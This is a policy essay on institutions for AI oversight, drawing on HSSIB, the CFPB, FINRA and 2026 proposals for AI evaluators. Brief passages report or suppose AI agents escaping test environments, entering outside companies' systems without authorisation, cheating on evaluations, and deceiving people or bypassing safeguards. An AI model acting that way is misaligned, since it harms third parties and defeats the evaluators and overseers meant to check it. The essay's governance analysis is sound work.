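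HSSIB says it published 16 reports containing 20 recommendations in the year to March 2026 and began another 16 investigations. It also says that better diagnosis of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, now helps more than 300 additional patients a year get life-saving treatment. If HSSIB's work produced even part of that improvement, a small number of investigations can have a large effect.

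But it is hard to know how much credit HSSIB deserves. Baker admits in *Building a safer future for patients* (2026) that one organisation is rarely responsible for a change in health care and that better results can take years to measure. The transport board can at least count how many of its recommendations recipients carried out, but even a similar count for HSSIB would not show how many patients were safer.

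### The plan to put it inside the regulator

HSSIB was less than two years old when Penny Dash, a doctor who had recently become chair of NHS England, recommended moving it into the CQC. The health secretary had asked her in 2024 to review the organisations responsible for patient safety. She found that they duplicated each other's work and that their investigations recommended many changes but led to few improvements. Ministers accepted all nine of her recommendations in July 2025, including making HSSIB a "discrete branch" of the CQC, according to UK Parliament.

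The Department of Health and Social Care argued that hospitals would take recommendations more seriously if they came from their regulator. The CQC would learn from HSSIB's investigators, who would keep their legal powers and the safe space. Other CQC staff would have no access to protected evidence. The department also promised to wait until the CQC had improved. This was wise, since HSJ's *Streeting* reports that Wes Streeting, then health secretary, had called HSSIB "successful" and the CQC "failing".

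Dash had identified a real problem, because a hospital that receives hundreds of recommendations may not know where to start. But HSSIB makes about 20 a year, so moving it would hardly shorten the list. The department also wanted the investigators to follow national priorities more closely, which might have made their work more useful to ministers but would also have made it easier to steer them away from an embarrassing subject.

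The CQC gave some of the best evidence against the merger. It told MPs in May 2026 that it did not yet know whether there was a workable solution that would "completely resolve this conflict" between investigating and regulating, according to Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'*. Its investigators might learn about a danger to patients that they could not reveal to colleagues who had the power to stop it, and its board would be accountable for information it was not allowed to see.

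The CQC could have ended up on both sides of a court case, with its regulators asking a judge to admit an investigation report as evidence and its investigators fighting to keep it out (Patient Safety Learning, 2026). Pulse's *Health Bill could force CQC to take itself to court* reports that Jeremy Hunt, who was health secretary when the investigation branch opened, gave MPs the same warning.

Some objectors worried that witnesses might not trust the CQC's investigators to keep what they said confidential, because the CQC has a legal duty to act on information it receives. Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reports that NHS safety managers raised this concern. Even a perfectly enforced barrier inside the CQC would be of limited use if nurses and doctors did not trust it.

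In a debate covered by Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review*, an MP asked why the government would pay for a transfer if the investigations would continue unchanged. Ministers could answer that the move would give the recommendations more influence, though they could have achieved much of that by having the CQC check whether hospitals had acted on HSSIB's advice, which is close to what the MPs had proposed in 2015. The move would also have left nobody well placed to investigate the CQC when its inspections missed a problem.

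HSSIB did not campaign publicly against the plan. In May it said it was focusing on keeping investigation separate from regulation within the CQC (HSSIB, 2026). A public body cannot easily oppose the ministers who fund it, so this restraint is weak evidence that HSSIB liked the plan. MPs were freer to object, and Labour members joined the Conservative health spokesman in criticising the plan in June's debate on the Health Bill. One amendment would have kept the transfer but created a committee inside the CQC to oversee the investigators (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 59*).

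By 21 October 2026 the government had given way on the transfer. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026), an official summary updated the next day, lists "preserving HSSIB's current status in legislation" among the government's proposals. The bill was still in the House of Lords in mid-November, and its text still provided for the transfer, according to Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026). HSSIB will therefore be secure only when Parliament removes those provisions.

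The 2022 Act probably helped save HSSIB. Ministers could not abolish it without a new law, so they had to defend their plan in public for months while the CQC, Hunt and MPs from several parties criticised it. Congress had no comparable chance to object when the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was not established by statute. Still, a determined government with a large majority can repeal a law.

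### Testimony and test results

An investigator of AI incidents would need the same protection for witnesses. Suppose an engineer switched off a safeguard to finish a test on time, and an agent then escaped. The engineer is more likely to admit this to someone who cannot fine the company or pass the confession to a colleague who can. The EU AI Office collects incident reports and helps the Commission punish developers, so companies have a reason to tell it only what the law requires. A European investigator should therefore be separate from the AI Office, and a law should protect what witnesses tell the investigator.

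An AI evaluation body that only tests models depends much less on testimony, because it can observe what a model does and another team can repeat the test. Spending a few years inside a host organisation, without a statute of its own, would harm such a body less than it harmed the English branch, provided that developers keep giving it access to their models. An incident investigator should have its statute from the first day, because a witness who has been exposed once may not speak openly again.

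## The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau: a year of preparation inside the Treasury

England's health investigators spent six and a half years inside the NHS, partly because nobody had set a date for them to leave. The US Congress avoided that mistake in 2010 when it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates mortgages, credit cards and other consumer financial products. The law gave the Treasury about a year to build the bureau, which would then become independent, with a single director and funding that did not depend on annual votes in Congress.

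The preparation mostly went well. The bureau's independence has proved weaker than Congress intended, and in 2025 its acting director tried to dismiss nearly all its staff.

### A departure date in the law

Before 2010, seven federal agencies shared the job of protecting borrowers, and most had other priorities, such as keeping banks solvent. The Dodd-Frank Act of 21 July 2010 transferred these functions to the bureau.

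The treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner, had 60 days to choose a transfer date between six and twelve months after the Act, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Designated Transfer Date*. He could postpone the transfer until as late as 18 months after the Act, but only if he explained to Congress why an orderly transfer was not feasible sooner. He chose 21 July 2011, according to a note in the US Code. That was the last day available without an extension.

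The bureau gained its powers in stages. Thorson and Coleman (2011), the inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, explained them in a letter to Congress.

| Stage | Who was in charge | What the bureau could do |
|---|---|---|
| July 2010 to July 2011 | Treasury secretary | Hire staff, negotiate transfers, set up offices and pay, join other regulators' bank examinations |
| After the transfer date, without a confirmed director | Treasury secretary | Write rules under existing consumer laws, examine banks with more than $10 billion in assets, take over lawsuits |
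| Once the Senate confirmed a director | Director | Also supervise lenders that are not banks, and use new powers against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices |

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, paid for the work from its own earnings. The Treasury made its first request, for $18.4 million, three weeks after the Act passed, and by June 2011 it had asked for more than $135 million. Unlike most hosts, the Treasury did not have to fund the new body from its own budget, so it had no financial reason to keep the bureau small.

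For two years, the law also barred the bureau from cutting the basic pay of employees who moved from other agencies or dismissing them without cause. Without that protection, an experienced examiner would have had to give up a secure job to join an agency that many members of Congress wanted to abolish. The old agencies had some influence over who left. For example, the US Code required the Federal Reserve's board and the bureau to agree on how many of the board's staff the new work required.

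Elizabeth Warren, a law professor who had proposed a similar agency in 2007, led the preparations. She was a special adviser to Geithner and an assistant to President Obama, and members of Congress asked whether anyone outside the White House could really supervise her. The Treasury replied that she had met or phoned Geithner at least seven times in her first few months. But Geithner had never put in writing which of his powers he had delegated to her. Thorson and Coleman reported the Treasury's view that the law did not require him to. Still, a written delegation takes little effort, and without one it is hard to establish later who authorised a decision.

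The bureau had an auditor from the start, because the Act gave that job to the Federal Reserve's inspector general. By contrast, the transport safety board was independent for 25 years before Congress gave an inspector general the power to audit its finances.

The Treasury began planning before the Act passed, and in May 2010 it commissioned a study of earlier agency mergers and start-ups. The bureau's planners also learned of a new agency where morale had suffered because it used six payroll systems to pay people for the same job. They therefore set up one pay system before the transferred staff arrived, with salaries comparable to those at the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator. CAISI is not free to set its own pay in this way.

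A week before the transfer, *Review of CFPB Implementation Planning Activities* (2011), by the Federal Reserve and Treasury Offices of Inspector General, found the bureau's plans appropriate. The review relied on planning documents and interviews with the bureau's own officials, so it could not show whether the plans would work. It also found that the bureau had filled only 19 of 35 posts at assistant-director level and had nobody in charge of the whole division for supervision and enforcement. The bureau's complaints centre would handle only credit cards at first and refer other complaints to the existing regulators.

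The bureau opened on time anyway. That November it still relied on the Treasury's computer systems, according to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2011). A new body can become legally independent while still using its host's systems, and waiting for its own would only have delayed the bureau's independence.

### Where the examiners came from

The bureau could start quickly because other agencies already employed bank examiners, who check a bank's policies and records to see whether it follows the law. By 30 June 2011 it had offered transfers to 349 staff at those agencies, and 172 had accepted. Others had not yet replied, so the final acceptance rate may have been well above half.

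HousingWire reported that the bureau planned to start with more than 100 staff to examine 111 large institutions, and that many of the examiners came from four bank regulators. A provision in the US Code let the bureau's examiners join some of the other regulators' examinations before the transfer date, so they could practise before they had legal responsibility for the results. A future AI evaluation body could ask CAISI or AISI for a similar arrangement.

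New examiners received two weeks of orientation and training in interpersonal skills, then two weeks of practice on consumer cases. The Federal Reserve Board helped develop some of the course. The bureau trained a single group of examiners for both banks and other lenders, so that separate groups would not develop different habits.

The four-week course is much shorter than the year or more that a nuclear inspector needs to qualify. Bank regulators also commission their examiners, certifying after tests and supervised work that they can lead an examination. So the bureau's early examinations probably depended on people its predecessors had already trained. An AI body could copy the four-week course, but very few of its recruits would have examined a frontier model.

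The bureau's handbook was nearly finished three weeks before the transfer, and the first edition of its *Supervision and Examination Manual* appeared in October 2011. The manual explains how to plan and carry out an examination, with procedures for checking compliance with particular laws and templates for recording the results. The bureau could build on existing practice because bank regulators had long coordinated their standards and report forms through a joint council, so examiners from different agencies already shared much of their doctrine. AI evaluators would have to write a manual while still disagreeing about basic questions, such as whether a model that cheats on a test has failed it.

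Although the bureau had a manual, the Federal Reserve's inspector general told it in 2014 to finish examination reports sooner, according to a summary reposted by beSpacific. The inspector general also praised its progress in building a nationwide supervision programme. A late report on a bank is still useful because the bank will probably be selling similar loans, but an AI developer may have already replaced the model that a late report describes.

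### A power that waited for the Senate

Dodd-Frank's third stage, Senate confirmation of a director, let senators obstruct the law after it had passed. In May 2011, 44 Republican senators said they would block any nominee unless Congress replaced the post with a board and took control of the bureau's budget. Obama appointed Richard Cordray in January 2012 without a Senate vote, arguing that the Senate was in recess. The Senate confirmed him in July 2013, three years after the Act.

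Because of the dispute, until Cordray's appointment the bureau could examine large banks but not the payday lenders and other non-bank firms that Congress had particularly wanted it to supervise. Even after he was appointed, its use of the new powers was legally doubtful, because in 2014 the Supreme Court invalidated other appointments Obama had made the same way on the same day.

There was a reasonable case for withholding new powers until somebody accountable was in charge, but Congress could have let an acting head use them after, say, six months. If an AI law made the body's access to unreleased models depend on having a confirmed director, developers who disliked the law could block that access just by persuading enough senators to delay the confirmation vote.

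### A director the president can dismiss

Congress gave the bureau's director a five-year term and let the president dismiss the director only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 2020, in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this protection was unconstitutional. The Court objected that one person held substantial executive power without answering to the president. It removed the protection but left the rest of the bureau in place.

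Presidents from both parties have used the ruling. On his first day in office in 2021, Joe Biden got Trump's director to resign, and Trump dismissed Biden's director, Rohit Chopra, in February 2025.

In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the way the bureau is funded. Most agencies can spend only what Congress votes them each year, but the bureau's director asks the Federal Reserve for the amount the bureau needs, up to a legal limit. Payday lenders argued that this bypassed Congress's constitutional control of public money. The Court disagreed by seven votes to two, holding that Congress need only pass a law that identifies the source of the money and its purpose.

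But the money comes only if the director asks for it, and since 2020 the president has been able to choose a director who will not. Russell Vought, the acting director, requested nothing for the last quarter of 2025. The bureau's officials argued that they could draw only on the Federal Reserve's "earnings", and that this meant profit rather than income, so there was nothing to draw on unless the Fed was running a surplus. Federal Reserve officials and some courts rejected this reading, according to Asianet Newsable's *US CFPB Asks $145M From Fed To Carry Out Its Authorities*. After a judge ordered the administration to keep requesting money, the bureau asked for $145 million in January 2026.

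Congress had meanwhile cut the limit on the bureau's funding from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Funding outside the annual budget means an agency doesn't have to bargain for money every year, but a majority in Congress that wants a smaller agency can still cut its funding.

In February 2025, Vought also announced plans to cut the staff by 90 percent. The employees' union sued, and a federal judge blocked the cuts. In March 2026, Vought proposed reducing the staff from 1,174 to 556, a cut of 53 percent. An appeals court refused to let the layoffs begin and returned the case to the judge, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Court declines to consider request to cut CFPB workforce* (2026).

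In July 2026 both sides agreed to pause the case until the Senate confirmed a new director, who could then keep, change or drop the plan. The order blocking the layoffs remained in force. If there is still no director by 3 January 2027, they must tell the judge the next day whether the pause should continue (National Law Review, *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan*, 2026). The bureau's finance chief told the court that it could afford its current staff indefinitely under the lower limit if costs grew slowly.

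The administration has also found ways to weaken the bureau without layoffs. *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog* (Cai, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the bureau said it would move all its staff to Washington, which would probably cause resignations. Another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had already ended the lease on the bureau's Washington headquarters six years early. The bureau had rented the building since its early days, when doing so seemed easier than looking for one. The choice of landlord matters for an agency with political enemies, because the landlord may be able to end the lease.

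Trump and Vought have both said they want to close the bureau. It still exists mainly because of the Dodd-Frank Act, which requires it to run particular offices and perform particular duties. The courts have considered whether it could still do so after the layoffs. But a judge can more easily keep examiners employed than make a hostile director send them on examinations.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

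In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the US Supreme Court ruled six to three against most of the protection that an American agency might still have had after 2020 from being led by a commission of several members instead of a single director. Trump had dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, a reason the law did not allow. Chief Justice Roberts held that the commissioners' protection from dismissal was "contrary to the separation of powers enshrined in the Constitution". The Court overruled the 1935 decision on which such commissions had relied.

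Most other commissions are probably exposed too, because the Court named three common powers that make an agency executive: writing rules that bind companies, deciding cases against them internally, and suing them on the government's behalf. An AI regulator that could fine a developer or block a release would clearly be executive.

The opinion gives some support for different treatment of a body that only tests models. It cites a 1976 case in which the Court distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress to legislate. But when Roberts gave examples of institutions that Congress had created without executive power, he named the Boy Scouts, a florists' society and Georgetown University. None is a government agency, so the examples do little to help a federal laboratory's case. The argument would also be weaker if the body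 could compel developers to hand over their models. A designer may therefore have to choose between guaranteed access to models and a chance of protecting the body's leaders.

The Federal Reserve is the main exception, because the Court sees it as part of a tradition going back to America's first national banks. On the day of the *Slaughter* ruling, the Court also refused, by five votes to four according to Ballotpedia News, to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her case continued. The consumer bureau is formally part of the Federal Reserve System, but its director has no protection from removal. Congress therefore could not make an AI regulator independent just by attaching it to the central bank.

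The ruling may affect ordinary staff too. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority described the president's power over subordinates very broadly and made no exception for civil service protections. The Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials, so an AI body should not assume that its examiners are protected.

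### What a designer can still use

Congress can still give a new agency its own source of money. To avoid the weakness in the bureau's design, it should make the transfer automatic, so that the agency's head does not have to request it, and set a fixed amount that rises with inflation. The law should also define the source precisely enough to prevent disputes over the meaning of "earnings". A hostile head might still refuse to spend the money, but would find it harder to claim that there was none.

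Congress can also still impose a duty to publish, which CAISI lacks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. A law could set a deadline for each assessment and require the tester to send the full version to named congressional committees. The president could still dismiss the director, but the next director would have the same duty. The law would have to specify who can sue if a report does not appear, because the duty might otherwise be hard to enforce.

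Congress can also require technical qualifications for the agency's leaders, as it does for some members of the transport safety board, and let the agency match the pay of better-paid regulators, as the consumer bureau did. If the law listed tests that the agency must carry out every year, a court could use the list to judge whether layoffs had gone too far. The list should describe the risks to test for, not the methods, because the methods will change.

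Voting rules are less reliable. Congress could require a quorum before a commission acts, or a majority large enough to need at least one vote from the other party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can leave an agency unable to act quickly or at all. They also make it easy for a hostile president to stop the agency's work by dismissing members. When Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board had too few members left to decide cases. This risk is another reason to give an AI evaluation body a single head.

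The remaining option is to put the testers outside the executive branch, either in a private organisation or in an office that works for Congress. One such office is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which already has staff who assess new technologies. Its head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. An AI testing team there could criticise the White House, or a Commerce Department that promotes American AI, without asking either for permission to publish.

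But a team at the GAO could only inform. It could not order a developer to change a model, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The team would also need the intelligence agencies' cooperation to test for some of the most serious threats, and developers might be less willing to share an unreleased model with an office that reports to hundreds of politicians. Congress could also close the team by ending its funding, as it did with its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

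## A body paid for by industry: the 2026 proposals for AI

A private testing organisation would also be outside the executive branch and could pay experts more than a government office can. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one funded mostly by AI developers and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American brokerage firms. Others want the government to license many private evaluators instead. All these proposals use the industry's money, so it matters a great deal whether a developer that pays can also choose its examiner or keep the results private.

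### The Hassabis plan

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the new Standards Body write tests for the most capable AI models. It would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests that concern national security. It would also decide which models count as "frontier", using benchmarks that it updates as AI improves, and models below that level would be exempt. Foreign models and open models, which anyone can download, could face the same tests if they reached the frontier.

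At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) gives the period as at least 30 days, but Hassabis proposed a maximum of 30 days, the same as in President Trump's order of 2 June. With only a maximum, a developer could submit a model the day before its release and still follow the rules.

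The tests would check for dangerous skills in cyberattacks and biology, and for agents that deceive people or try to bypass safeguards. Developers would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them private, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would replace outdated tests, perhaps every three months.

Independent experts would hold most of the board's seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis told Axios he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year. If the risks became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

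Among his rivals, Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. Developers could keep finding faults in the tests for years, and some of those faults would be real. Yoshua Bengio, who advised the British taskforce, told reporters that he understood the pragmatic argument for a voluntary start but wanted a precise roadmap to a mandatory system. Congress could provide one by setting a date, as it did for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and by making the government explain any delay.

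### The Treasury's version

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, according to Claims Journal's version of the report. The new body would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. Wall Street firms worried about AI cyberattacks would help the AI companies set safety standards.

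Including the banks is a good idea, because they would suffer from weak standards. Defenders of the transport safety board's party system similarly argue that people with opposing interests will expose each other's excuses. But the anonymous officials who described the plan left its most important parts open: what the body would test, who would fund it, and what authority the SEC would have over AI companies.

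In July Trump had not yet reviewed the plan, and the White House has not announced such a body since. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August the White House reviewed its own model-vetting framework with several AI companies but had no plans to publish it. In September the White House chose a voluntary accord. The body now looks very unlikely to open by the end of the year, which was Hassabis's target. The idea could return through the Super Intelligence Force, whose leader, Jay Clayton, supervised FINRA when he chaired the SEC.

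### How FINRA works

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses the people who sell securities, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes. It is a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Members can't simply leave when they dislike a decision, because federal law requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to belong.

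FINRA examines each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. Examiners ask for records, interview staff and tell the firm what it must correct. They pass serious cases to FINRA's enforcement staff, who can seek a fine, a suspension or expulsion. A firm that loses can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Most of FINRA's new rules also need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can change existing ones.

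Members of the public must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that this protection can weaken through "composition drift", in which the public members acquire new conflicts of interest over time and the board's attention shifts away from what the public needs.

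Critics say FINRA is too lenient. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but did not use it in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that handle securities disputes, so it has an interest in finding bad brokers, but Kahn notes that it based its analysis on public records.

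Courts have also limited what FINRA can do alone. FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, through a fast-track procedure. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that it probably could not do so before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because Congress may not give government power to an unsupervised private body. The ruling was narrow and left FINRA in place. In 2025 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to the private company that administers telephone subsidies, because the Federal Communications Commission had the final say.

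A private AI body could therefore test models and recommend blocking a release, but a government agency would probably have to approve the block before it took effect. The agency would need staff who could understand the test results within days. The SEC would be a strange choice to supervise the body because it specialises in securities. Other agencies already supervise self-regulatory organisations. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees one for futures trading, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees a similar body that writes reliability standards for the electricity grid. Kahn is therefore wrong that only the SEC has explicit authority to delegate powers to such organisations. Congress could let any agency with the right expertise supervise the AI body, including CAISI if it grew.

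FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so most of them have little influence as individual payers. An AI body might have six members. If they paid equal shares, the body would lose a sixth of its income if one left, which could give each member influence over it.

### Five unresolved questions

Nguyen and colleagues think a body modelled on FINRA could work, but that its success depends on five questions Hassabis left open.

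| Question | What could go wrong | Their remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The companies that pay influence the body's judgement | Write standards with money from outside the industry, and use industry money for shared testing tools |
| National security | Spies target a body with early access to every model, or intelligence agencies take it over | Let a small group with security clearances pass on threat intelligence, and agree in advance what to classify |
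| Legitimacy | Allies and the public distrust an American industry body that ignores jobs and privacy | Reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protect money for testing effects on people's rights |
| Access and talent | Developers decide what evaluators see and employ most of the people who could test models | Tie funding to access for several years, and make evaluation a career |
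| Measurement | Tests become outdated, and a certificate may no longer fit a model that has changed | Certify developers' processes and monitoring, and call early results provisional |

Putting payment and model access in one agreement would address a weakness that the British institute discovered in September. A developer would commit to pay and to share its models for several years, including those it uses only internally. It would not be allowed to pay its fee, enjoy the good publicity and still withhold its most dangerous model. But a developer that broke the agreement might release the model long before a court heard the case, so the agreement should include an automatic penalty.

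The rule on standards is much stricter than anything in Hassabis's plan. Nguyen and colleagues would not let any AI company money pay for defining what "safe" means, but they do not say who would pay instead. Congress is the obvious candidate, but it gives CAISI only about $10 million a year. Foundations could help, though some get their money from people who own shares in AI companies.

The industry would still pay for testing tools, and these can also affect results. METR's scores for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. Whoever builds a scoring tool must choose a default for settings like this, and many evaluators will probably never change it. The people who write the standards should therefore choose the defaults too.

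Nguyen and colleagues suggest that yet another set of institutions run the tests, pairing RAND, which has experience with classified research, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. This would keep the jobs separate but spread the few experts over more organisations. Developers could lend engineers to build the tools, which would free more of the independent experts to do the testing.

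Their advice on measurement conflicts with Hassabis's plan to make models pass a test before release. A test that produces only provisional results is a poor basis for keeping a product off the market. A law could first require developers to submit their models for testing and publish the results, then add a pass mark for each risk once the method for measuring it is good enough.

### How far the credit-rating comparison holds

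Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade the securities they sold. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could go to another, so lenient agencies won business. The agencies gave top grades to securities built on risky mortgages, and investors trusted those grades until the housing market collapsed. Nguyen and colleagues consider this the closest comparison to AI companies that fund their own evaluators.

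The comparison with credit rating agencies fits a market of competing evaluators better than it fits Hassabis's single body. A developer can't shop around when there is only one examiner and the fee is the same whatever the result. During the voluntary phase, though, a developer could stop submitting models, and the body might be lenient to keep it from leaving, much as the rating agencies were lenient with banks.

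Two other problems with the credit rating agencies could arise under both designs. The agencies relied on a few investment banks for much of their most profitable work, and AI evaluators would have even fewer customers. Banks also knew how the agencies calculated their grades, so they could design securities that barely qualified for the top one. A developer that had helped write a test could similarly train its model to pass it, which is a good reason for the body to write private tests from the beginning.

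AI evaluators might be harder to judge than rating agencies. When borrowers default, anyone can compare an agency's grades with what happened. But if an evaluator misses a dangerous ability and nobody misuses it, the mistake stays hidden, so a careless evaluator could have a good reputation for years. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a partial solution from forensic science, where overseers can slip test cases into a laboratory's routine work without telling the staff. An overseer could give evaluators a model with a known dangerous ability and see which of them find it.

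### Licensing many evaluators

An independent verification organisation is a private evaluator that a government licenses or recognises to check AI systems. Fathom argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that governments cannot keep pace with AI and that companies cannot be trusted to judge themselves. Fathom promotes the idea, so its account of growing support is not neutral, but several states have passed laws on independent verification.

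Everyone who proposes such a system has to decide who pays, who chooses the evaluator and who sees the result.

| Proposal or law | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's Standards Body | Mostly the industry | Nobody, because one body is in charge of testing | Hassabis does not say |
| Pooled fund (Kalkar and colleagues) | Companies, through compulsory fees | A separate fund administrator | The company and the overseer see everything, and the public gets a short statement |
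| Federal clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | The clearinghouse | Presumably the clearinghouse, which oversees auditors |
| California's SB 813 | Presumably the company that wants an evaluation | Presumably the same company | The law requires no evaluation, so there may be no result |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer, within limits | Kalkar and colleagues do not say |
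| White House accord | Each company | Presumably each company | A committee of the company's own board |
| FRONTIER Act | Presumably the developer | Commerce licenses evaluators, and the developer may choose among them | Presumably Commerce, which can issue emergency orders |

Kalkar and colleagues offer the most detailed protection against companies shopping around for a lenient evaluator. Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan that states the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee would reject inadequate bids before comparing prices. The company could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest or the wrong skills, but it could not pick a replacement. Evaluators would be paid for completing stages of the work, whatever they found.

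If a company refused to hand over evidence, an arbitrator would settle the dispute. The evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by hiding its problems. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they examine, a rule that Congress imposed on financial auditors in 2002. This rule would matter for partnerships like Anthropic's evaluation partnership with Accenture, which is mainly a consulting company.

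The plan would be slow for frontier models. Leading developers release a new one about every two months, so a committee could not run a full competition for each. It would have to choose evaluators in advance so that they are ready to start when a model arrives. Most of the institutions in the plan, including the fund administrator and the arbitrator, also do not exist yet.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a simpler version, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees and assign an auditor to each job. But companies would pay only if they opted in, so the system would need to offer them an incentive, such as more favorable treatment from regulators or insurers.

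In May 2010 the Senate voted to apply the same idea to credit ratings, by having a board assign each security to a rating agency instead of letting banks choose. The final law required the SEC to study the proposal first, and the SEC never adopted it. Assigning evaluators is therefore still a promising answer to the problem of 2008, but nobody has tested it on credit ratings. AI may be a better place to try it, because AI companies don't yet have long relationships with established evaluators.

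### What the states and the accord require

In September 2026 California passed the first American law for designating independent verification organisations. Under SB 813 an evaluator can apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation by showing that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. Companies do not have to use a designated organisation. A second law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

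Illinois did the reverse. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028, but it does not name an agency to approve the auditors. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. An auditor that earns a large part of its income from one developer is hard to call financially independent, so the strength of this requirement depends heavily on how Illinois applies it. California's list of approved evaluators could help Illinois developers find suitable auditors.

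Connecticut is trying a different incentive. It will select up to five organisations to check companies in a pilot programme, and a company that passes can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit. This could persuade companies to take part, but it also gives them a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

The White House accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, calls for four layers of control. Crowell & Moring lists them as internal controls on models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of each company's board, which receives the reports. The committee's members may be independent of the managers, but they still have a duty to the company, and the public may learn nothing.

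Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The accord says only that it may make sense to turn the promises into law "over time". The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, so it could perhaps punish a company that publicly claimed to follow the accord and did not. That would do little about a company that kept its promise to hire an auditor but chose a lenient one.

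The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could cause a separate problem under antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. Hassabis's body would face the same risk if it organised a slowdown, so Congress should say clearly when such coordination is legal.

### Reporting an imminent danger

The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Having private evaluators assess models while a public official makes the decision would fit the court rulings on FINRA.

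In October Anthropic offered lawmakers a draft bill with a similar trigger. Kalkar and colleagues report that the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The potential harm would have to be at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Few evaluations could prove this. A tester may be able to show that a model would help someone build a weapon, but not that anyone is about to do so. With recursive self-improvement, proof might come too late, as the British institute's directors warned. An evaluator who suspects a serious danger should have to tell Commerce before the evidence is conclusive, and Commerce should be able to delay the release briefly while a second evaluator checks.

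### When the evaluator causes the accident

Private evaluators can cause harm themselves. In 2026, AI models being tested by a private contractor entered the systems of outside companies that had never agreed to take part. The British institute is a public body, and its agents also took unauthorised actions on the live internet. But ministers and MPs can question the institute, while a contractor answers mainly to its client, which may also prefer to keep an accident quiet.

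A licence could bind private evaluators to rules of conduct like those the British institute needs. It could also require them to check that a test environment is closed and, if an agent escapes, to tell the victims and the government within a fixed time. Kalkar and colleagues propose withdrawing the licence of an evaluator that mishandles a company's secrets, and regulators could do the same to one that repeatedly lets agents escape.

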